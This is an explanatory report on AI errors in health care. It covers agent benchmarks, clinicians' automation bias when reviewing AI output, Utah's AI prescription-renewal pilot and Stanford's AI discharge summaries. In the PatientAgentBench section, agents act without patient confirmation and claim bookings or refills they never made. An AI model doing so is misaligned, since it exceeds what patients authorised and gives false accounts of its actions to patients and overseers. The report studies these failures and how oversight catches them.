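A false claim about an action can be more dangerous than a false claim in a document, because a patient may wait for something that nobody has arranged. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 15 tools for booking appointments, requesting prescriptions, arranging remote consultations and updating patients' details. The tools operate in a simulated primary care system that keeps track of changes, so a slot is no longer available once an agent books it. Another AI model plays the patient and sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls.

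The researchers, who work for Amazon, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on the same 1,200 scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using both the messages and the record of tool calls. The pass mark was an average of 3.

On workflow accuracy, which covers the correct use of tools and confirmation with the patient, the four strongest models passed in 97% to 98% of conversations. The weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed in 58%. The models' failures differed in kind as well as in number:

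- **Skipped confirmations.** Agents acted before the patient had agreed, although their instructions told them to confirm important actions first. One simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?" This was the main cause of low scores among the weaker agents, and it also occurred in the strongest.
- **Unverified results.** Some agents based on Claude models told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when the booking tool had returned 3 July. This is a silent error, which shows only when someone compares the message with the booking.
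- **Invented completions.** Agents said that they had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when they had not called any tool. This was concentrated in the two Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS-120B, another of the weaker models, rarely did it and offered the patient a workaround instead, so overall ability does not fully explain the difference.

A supervisor who read only the messages would be misled as easily as the patient. The record of tool calls shows whether the agent submitted the refill, and a program can compare that record with what the agent told the patient. Detecting skipped confirmations requires more judgement, because the checker must decide whether the patient's words amounted to consent.

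The two models that scored the conversations were also among the ten tested, and they finished first and second overall. The scoring was blind to which model had produced each conversation, but the two models may still give higher scores to answers like their own. To check the scoring, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations. Their average was within one point of the AI score in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the dimension, but one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. On workflow accuracy, the AI scores were on average 0.67 points lower than the clinicians' scores, so the AI scoring does not seem to have been lenient in general.

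The researchers also reduced the failures by rewriting an agent's instructions while keeping the same model. They used the benchmark's results to add clinical screening and safety rules. The agent's overall score rose by 0.21 points, and its pass rates came close to 99% on every dimension. Because they adapted the agent to the same benchmark, the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that some of these errors come from a model's instructions, and that an organisation could reduce them without waiting for a better model.

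### False claims that outlast new evidence

In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether models correct themselves as new evidence arrives during a diagnosis. They made eight versions of each of 90 cases. One version was unchanged, and the other seven used every combination of three disruptions: leaving out an important finding, inserting a contradiction, and delivering test results late. An inserted contradiction might be a positive hepatitis B test in a case where the other markers are negative.

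The researchers ran three leading models on each of the benchmark's three tracks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the text cases. A judge model extracted the factual claims from each reply and marked those that the information released so far did not support. It then checked whether the tested model later repeated each unsupported claim, reasoned from it or used it in the final diagnosis.

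The disruptions had little effect on how often models made new unsupported claims, but they more often caused existing ones to persist and spread into later reasoning. The most damaging combination was a missing finding with late test results. The table gives the results for the cases with images.

| Model | Contradictions detected, undisturbed case | Contradictions detected, finding missing and results late | Final evidence supported, undisturbed case | Final evidence supported, finding missing and results late |
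|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 75% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 39% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 29% | 95% | 89% |

For all three models, the share of final evidence supported by the case fell by only 6 percentage points. Someone who checked only the evidence cited for the final diagnosis would have seen little change, even though the models had missed far more contradictions along the way.

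These percentages come from 15 cases, and probably from fewer in the disrupted condition, because neither of its disruptions inserts a contradiction. When the researchers also inserted contradictions, the models detected 94% to 100% of them. Perhaps models detect contradictions in the case notes but miss conflicts between late results and their own earlier assumptions. This would fit the earlier suggestion that agents mostly fix the errors they can see.

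The scoring is another weakness, because the benchmark's automatic scores for ordinary tasks had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings on 440 answers. The judge that tracked the false claims had a different task and may be more accurate, but people need to read the same conversations to confirm its findings.

### From simulated errors to harm in a clinic

The experiments provide their strongest evidence on how errors travel. In DELEGATE-52, each session began without memory of the last, so the damage must have passed between sessions through the documents. In the pathology case, the log contains the false description and the discussion that built on it. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are also informative if the differences are large. Scoring quirks are unlikely to explain a gap between 58% and 98% on PatientAgentBench, but they could easily change the order of the top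 four models, whose overall scores ranged from 4.16 to 4.25.

The absolute rates in these experiments are a poor guide to a working clinic and could be too high or too low. Vatanparvar and colleagues made two-thirds of their scenarios complicated, and Ding and colleagues disrupted their cases to provoke failures. None of the experiments included a receptionist who knows the patient or a pharmacist who phones about an odd prescription. On the other hand, the documents in DELEGATE-52 were short and the instructions complete. When Laban and colleagues lengthened the documents from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91.4 to 59.9. A patient's full record can be far longer.

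Estimating a rate of harm from an error rate also requires knowing who catches the errors and what happens to the rest. Suppose an agent tells 100 of 10,000 patients, or 1%, the wrong date for an appointment. A reminder sent directly from the booking system corrects the date for 85 of them, 10 miss a routine visit and rebook, and 5 miss an important one. A simulation could estimate how many patients are told the wrong date, but how many are corrected depends on the clinic's reminders and staff, and how many miss an important visit depends on why they needed to be seen.

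## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

The person who reviews an agent's work partly determines how many of its errors reach a patient. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers plant mistakes in AI output, or pick cases where the AI is wrong, and count how many the reviewers correct. Most of these experiments test doctors, not office staff. The doctors usually have the case in front of them, unlike the clerk with the evening list.

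### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines complacency as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. Complacency differs from automation bias, which concerns how people use a system's output. When errors are rare, reviewers may become less attentive over time, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement, and miss the few errors that occur.

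In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both bias and complacency to the way people allocate attention. A clerk with 120 entries and a ringing phone gives her attention to whatever seems most likely to need it, and a list that was right yesterday seems unlikely to. If this explanation is correct, telling her to be careful will achieve little while other tasks compete for her attention.

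*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person adopts a wrong output, as when the clerk approves the false diabetes code. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when step 2 leaves out the new blood pressure drug and the clerk doesn't add it. Auditors of clinical notes also use "omission" for a fact missing from a note, whether or not anyone has reviewed the note.

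### Errors planted in replies to patients

The experiment closest to the evening sign-off is by Biro and colleagues (2025). As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 messages from patients, with replies drafted by AI. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

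- a misspelt drug name,
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination,
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

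A catch rate of one-third is well below the 80% assumed earlier for a reviewer with the source at hand. At that rate, reviewers in the letter example would miss 390 of the 585 faulty letters instead of 117. The rate was this low even though the physicians had the patients' own messages and the child's case showed textbook signs of ketoacidosis.

The study also shows why edits are a poor measure of scrutiny. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% left its error in. So for every faulty draft, at least four of the 20 physicians changed something else and missed the error, and anyone relying on a log of edits would have counted them as active reviewers.

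Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That is possible, but 18 drafts are few for attention to wear down, and a plausible reply may mislead a busy reader even the first time. The study measured how often physicians catch errors in drafts. Because it had no group that wrote replies unaided, it cannot show whether the drafts made the replies worse, since some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

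Live use may differ from the experiments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

Researchers disagree about whether missing facts are harder to catch than false ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* states that they are, which is intuitive because an omission leaves the reviewer nothing in the text to check. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians in Biro's study caught both at roughly the same rate. That comparison rests on four planted errors, which are too few to settle the question.

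### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

In a randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a model's mistakes. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

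*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group was also offered sound advice in three cases, so if the harm fell entirely on the other three, the difference there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

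In the trial, even trained doctors with over 12 minutes per case performed worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. Every participant had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a similar design that tried to make reviewers less likely to accept wrong advice. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how accurate the advice was likely to be. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

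The traffic light averaged the ratings of three models from different families. Other models may be better at spotting errors that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's advice than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, because models tend to share errors. The benefit in practice could therefore be smaller. People also have to act on warnings. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians at first left about as many serious alerts unresolved as a comparison group did, and improved only after the provider had made the tool more reliable and actively promoted its use.

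### Reviewers with the evidence in front of them

Radiologists who assess a mammogram with AI advice have all the evidence the AI had. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

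| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap in the table comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Even so, the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a successful pilot, which would give an organisation's staff good reason to trust the system.

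Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone adopted a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Across all the images, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

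The 7% and the two-thirds in Biro's study measure different things, so the lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show the difference. Of the 736 decisions in that study, 23, or 3%, went from right to wrong after the physician saw the AI's answer. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. The 35% is a better measure of how well a reviewer resists an error, because the 3% is a share of all decisions, including many where the AI was right or the physician had been wrong from the start.

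Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. It ran on Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How the physicians used the advice depended heavily on whether they thought that a source supported it:

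| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The lower row is based on 48 decisions, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to supportive sources. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. The pattern still matters for workflows, because linking each output to its source is a common remedy for lost provenance. If the evening list linked the false diabetes code to the cardiologist's sentence about the mother, that sentence would appear at a glance to confirm the code because it contains the words "type 2 diabetes".

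### When review removes most errors

Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical model from Google, reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked, because it is based on their own reports.

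Reviewers also do well if finding errors is their whole task. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched radiology reports for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. Measured against the middle of each range, these counts are roughly 87%, 77% and 70% of the number planted, although some of the logged errors may not have been planted. The radiologists raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

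Reviewers can differ widely on the same task, so an organisation that tests only its best reviewer may greatly overestimate what others catch. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source documents and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without assistance, they identified 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. All three highlighted more when software flagged possible omissions.

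Differences in how hard the AI's output was to check probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of the mammography study. *For the record* also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note about a consultation. To check a BI-RADS rating, a radiologist has to read the mammogram again, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

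Many errors in administrative workflows are easy to check once the right document is open. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, according to an AI summary, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of worsening control. Nothing in the summary alone gave reason to doubt this, but a clinician who consulted the full record found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose and that the repeat blood test had not been done yet.

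### When people override correct output

Review can also add errors. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, the physician rejected CORA's answer in 61 of 171 decisions. *Trusting the Tool* calls underuse of automation "disuse" and notes that false alarms often cause it.

A trial published in 2024 suggests that most of a language model's advantage in diagnosis can disappear when a physician uses it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

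Later trials are more favourable to physicians working with AI. In one, 92 physicians managing complex cases did significantly better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, according to NEJM Clinician, but they took longer with GPT-4, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved diagnosis whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. A JAMA essay, which Medical Economics reported in August 2026, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so human oversight could make care worse.

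In the letter example, an end reviewer with Biro's catch rate would correct 195 of the 585 faulty letters. If she also wrongly changed 2% of the 9,415 correct ones, she would introduce 188 new errors, leaving the practice with almost as many faulty letters as before. But the essay's argument is weaker for this kind of work than for diagnosis, because a clerk who opens the letter is comparing two texts and doesn't need to be a better diagnostician than the model to see that the mother is the one with diabetes.

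### From the test session to the evening batch

The experiments differ from a daily sign-off in what reviewers can see and how often they meet an error:

| Setting | What the reviewer has besides the AI output | How common errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients, in PcMED Project's summary | The patient's message | 4 in 18 drafts |
| Diagnosis with ChatGPT-4o, by Qazi and colleagues | The written case and usual resources | 3 in 6 cases |
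| Mammograms, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | The image | 12 in the last 40 |
| Dermatology with CORA, by Chanda and colleagues | The question and CORA's sources | About 1 in 8 questions |
| The clerk's evening list (invented example) | Nothing, unless she opens the letter | About 1 in 17 letters |

Some real products have error rates as high as those in the experiments. *One note in three* (2026) found verified failures in about a third of the notes that three commercial AI scribes produced, or a quarter excluding invented identities and dates. The clerk's letters, by contrast, contain many kinds of error, each of them rare. Under the earlier assumptions, step 2 falsely records a relative's diabetes in 5 of 10,000 letters, so she would meet that error about once every 17 working days.

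None of these clinical experiments tested the same reviewers at two error rates, such as 20% and 1%, so the size of the vigilance effect in this kind of work is uncertain. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test with programmers, described earlier, in which they blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. Even the early rate was well below Biro's one-third, although the task was different.

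Review time differs as much as visibility. At the pace Qazi and colleagues allowed, 120 letters would take 25 hours. The clinicians in *CARE* spent 8.4 seconds on each source sentence without flags. For letters of 20 sentences, that is 2.8 minutes each, or 5.6 hours for the batch, close to the six hours estimated earlier. A clerk who signs off the list in half an hour has 15 seconds per letter.

The published catch rates probably overstate the share of errors that someone who sees only the list would catch. They are a better guide for a clerk who opens every letter, but she might do better than Biro's physicians because her task is simpler, or worse because she has less training and more letters. A practice would have to plant errors in its own batches to find out.

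More experience helps reviewers to a limited extent. It reduced reliance on the AI in both the mammography and pathology studies. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians gained the most from a model's suggestions and specialists gained nothing, but the gain was markedly smaller when the suggestions were biased. The staff an organisation most wants to support with AI may therefore be the least able to review the AI's output.

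Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, a method called cognitive forcing, may also help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI when they work this way. However, Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The method also saves much less work, because a clerk who codes each letter before seeing the system's codes is doing the job that the practice bought the system to do.

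### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who signs off an error may be blamed for it even if she had little chance of catching it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it, despite having had limited control over what happened. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

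The London case partly fits this description, because the NHS account focused on the reviewer's slip and the company behind the tool did not explain the false diagnosis. That reviewer had noticed the mistake, but a clerk who sees only a valid code on a list has no sign that anything is wrong. It would be harsh to call the clerk careless for missing an error when most of Biro's physicians missed theirs even though they could see the patient's message.

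The usual reply is that someone still has to be answerable. A patient with a false diagnosis needs a person who can correct the record, contact the insurer and stop the system if necessary. If no one's name is on the decision, the practice and the vendor can blame each other. AHRQ lists clear accountability structures, training and more transparent systems among the measures that helped aviation deal with the new errors autopilots introduced.

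The reply is sound, but organisations sometimes take it to justify more than it does. Someone can be accountable for correcting an error they could not have prevented. A signature gives the patient a person to turn to, but it does not show that anyone checked the work. *One note in three* observes that the reassurance offered about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note, which treats the signature as a safeguard.

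A practice could keep a named signatory without blaming the clerk for errors she had little power to prevent. She would sign only for what she had done, such as comparing each new diagnosis with its letter. The partner who decided that one person should clear 120 letters in an evening would sign for the errors that workload makes likely.

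## Studies of AI systems in use in health care

When an AI system is in daily use, nobody knows how many errors there are to find, as researchers do when they plant the errors themselves. The people responsible for the system therefore rely on what they can count, such as how often physicians agree with it or how many patients complain. Utah has published such figures for an AI system that renews prescriptions, and Stanford has rated AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays.

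### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Since about the start of 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The terms are set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, in return for monthly data. The system may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

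For each request, the system

1. verifies the patient's identity,
2. reads the name, drug and dose from a photo of the label or bottle,
3. looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records,
4. asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests,
5. decides from clinical guidelines whether a renewal is appropriate, and
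6. sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

Doctronic's AI system escalates a prescription renewal if it detects conflicting information, if Surescripts shows a different dose, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

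### From reviewing every case to sampling

The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

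In phase two, a patient may have taken the drug for days before a physician reviews the decision. In phase three, if the system issued 1,000 renewals in a month, physicians would review only 50 to 100 of them. Doctronic also plans to have a language model evaluate every conversation, but that model could miss the same errors as the first.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that in the first phase physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. But the agreement twice gives the number as the first 250 patients, without mentioning classes, and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts them the same way. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine groups, so a count by class would have required at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians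 may see only one or two cases of a given drug, or none, before the phase can end.

Accounts of phase two also differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. The office's director can amend the company's plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since the agreement was signed. If they have, sampling would replace full review 1,000 patients earlier than the agreement provides.

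The agreement also sets no pass mark for leaving a phase. It requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but neither rate has to reach a set figure. State officials have said that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. Whether it has done so is therefore a matter of judgement, based so far mainly on how often physicians agree with the AI.

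### What the first five months showed

The state released results for the first five months in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

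| The AI's decision | The physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommend renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the actual number of requests, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

A second round of review produced a higher figure. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it, because no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

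In *Healthcare AI*, undated slides for Utah's medical licensing board, state officials report that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This counts in the system's favour because it suggests that many of the disagreements reflect ordinary differences between physicians. But two physicians can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same incomplete information.

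### Why agreement is a weak measure of error

The reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient didn't mention it, the physician would usually not know about it.

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared Surescripts dispensing data with a full health record. The full record may include information missing from the Surescripts data, such as kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis that the patient does not volunteer. It may also show that a doctor stopped a drug at a recent visit, although the prescription still looks active in the Surescripts data.

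Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood pressure drug because it is making him faint, and he doesn't understand that the change is permanent. The bottle at home has his name on it, Surescripts shows nothing newer, and he reports no side effects because he hasn't taken the drug for a week. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician finds the case consistent and agrees, and the error is counted in the statistics as agreement. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point for "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process", but here the log would show sound reasoning from an incomplete history.

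The reviewers also work for or with the company whose system they assess, which can affect the results even if they are honest. A physician who regularly sees the same product's cases may come to accept its usual way of presenting them, and the company's procedures partly determine what counts as a disagreement. Automation bias may further increase agreement because the reviewers are assessing a decision the AI has already made.

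Other safety information has similar limits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". These findings are reassuring only about problems that somebody noticed. The man in the example would not file a report, because he would not know anything had gone wrong.

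According to the status page, an outside team also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users substantially less likely. The team tested manipulation, which is a different problem from an honest patient giving an incomplete history.

Agreement can also understate how well the system works. A physician who asks for a laboratory result has not necessarily found an error, and some of the 87 supposedly unnecessary escalations per 1,000 may have been sensible. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. If physicians judged some escalations unnecessary only because they lacked the full record, tuning would make the system repeat their mistakes. In phase three, physicians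 would also no longer see most of those cases, because they review every escalation but only a minority of approvals.

### The licensing board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a physician has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling prescriptions without this assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

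State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that licensed physicians were reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had assessed the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the pilot's rates of agreement and escalation.

The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it does little to defend phases two and three, in which the safeguard it relies on comes too late or covers only a sample. The officials' data also do not resolve the board's concern, because the AI and the reviewer can both approve a prescription for a patient on outdated treatment.

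The state makes a better argument when it compares the system with the practices it replaces. In the May memorandum, the office pointed out that covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Most states let pharmacists provide an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If some of them would otherwise run out of medication, an imperfect renewal may be safer for them.

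This argument has two limits, according to the same memorandum. The cases used for comparison often involve other sources of information, such as an examination in an emergency department or a pharmacist who knows the patient. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the purpose of the pilot.

The memorandum considered making access to the patient's health record, or a free telehealth appointment, a condition of renewal. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic encourages patients to accept one of the two and records why they decline. One reason was that physicians already reviewed every renewal in phase one, but this will no longer apply when the phase ends. Another was that the list of drugs already excluded those for which a full record matters most. But the memorandum also proposed requiring current laboratory values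 for three drugs on the list that prevent blood clots, requiring a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The original list was evidently less cautious than the memorandum assumed when it argued for the weaker rule.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, argued in a letter of 25 June about the later phases that agreement with reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use independently. It wanted independent evaluators to test whether the AI misses clinically significant issues, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

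Responsibility for errors was another point of dispute. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. This partly reverses the problem that Elish described, in which a person takes the blame for a system she barely controls. Patients can still sue the company, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

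### Changes up to November 2026

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The state had already set up a joint working group with the licensing board. Other earlier changes, listed in the slides for the board, included better use of health records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had removed two drugs by 4 November and had kept the programme, but it mentioned no move to phase two.

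In March, the Stanford summary noted that there were no plans for independent evaluation after deployment. Independent review has since begun, but neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare gives any results. The slides do not make clear what the review will test. They describe "third-party validation of reported data", which could mean confirming that Doctronic counted its agreements correctly. An evaluator could do that without identifying patients like the man whose drug the hospital had stopped.

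The state's newer pilots suggest that it took some of the criticism seriously. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state announced three more clinical pilots and a network of outside evaluators on 5 October. One of the companies, August AI, will also renew existing prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed prescribers will at first review its refills before patients receive them, and later review them retroactively. August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

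Another company, Nolla Health, lets AI write new prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10% each month. Doctronic's reviews follow the same pattern with larger numbers, but Nolla's drugs carry less risk and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees its reviews. This oversight removes one weakness of the Doctronic figures, the reviewers' tie to the company. It removes the other only if the reviewer can find out something about the patient that the AI did not.

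### Omissions in Stanford's hospital summaries

Someone who reads an AI-drafted summary of a hospital stay depends on what the AI selected from a much larger record, much as a physician who reviews a renewal in Utah depends on what the AI collected. In a pilot at Stanford, an AI system produced 1,274 such summaries, and physicians used them in 57% of discharges. Reviewers rated 100 of the summaries and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

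A summary can have more than one kind of fault, so these figures cannot be added to get a total error rate. Between 25 and 47 of the 100 summaries had at least one fault. If the 100 were typical, about 320 of the 1,274 summaries left something out, and about 25 contained something invented.

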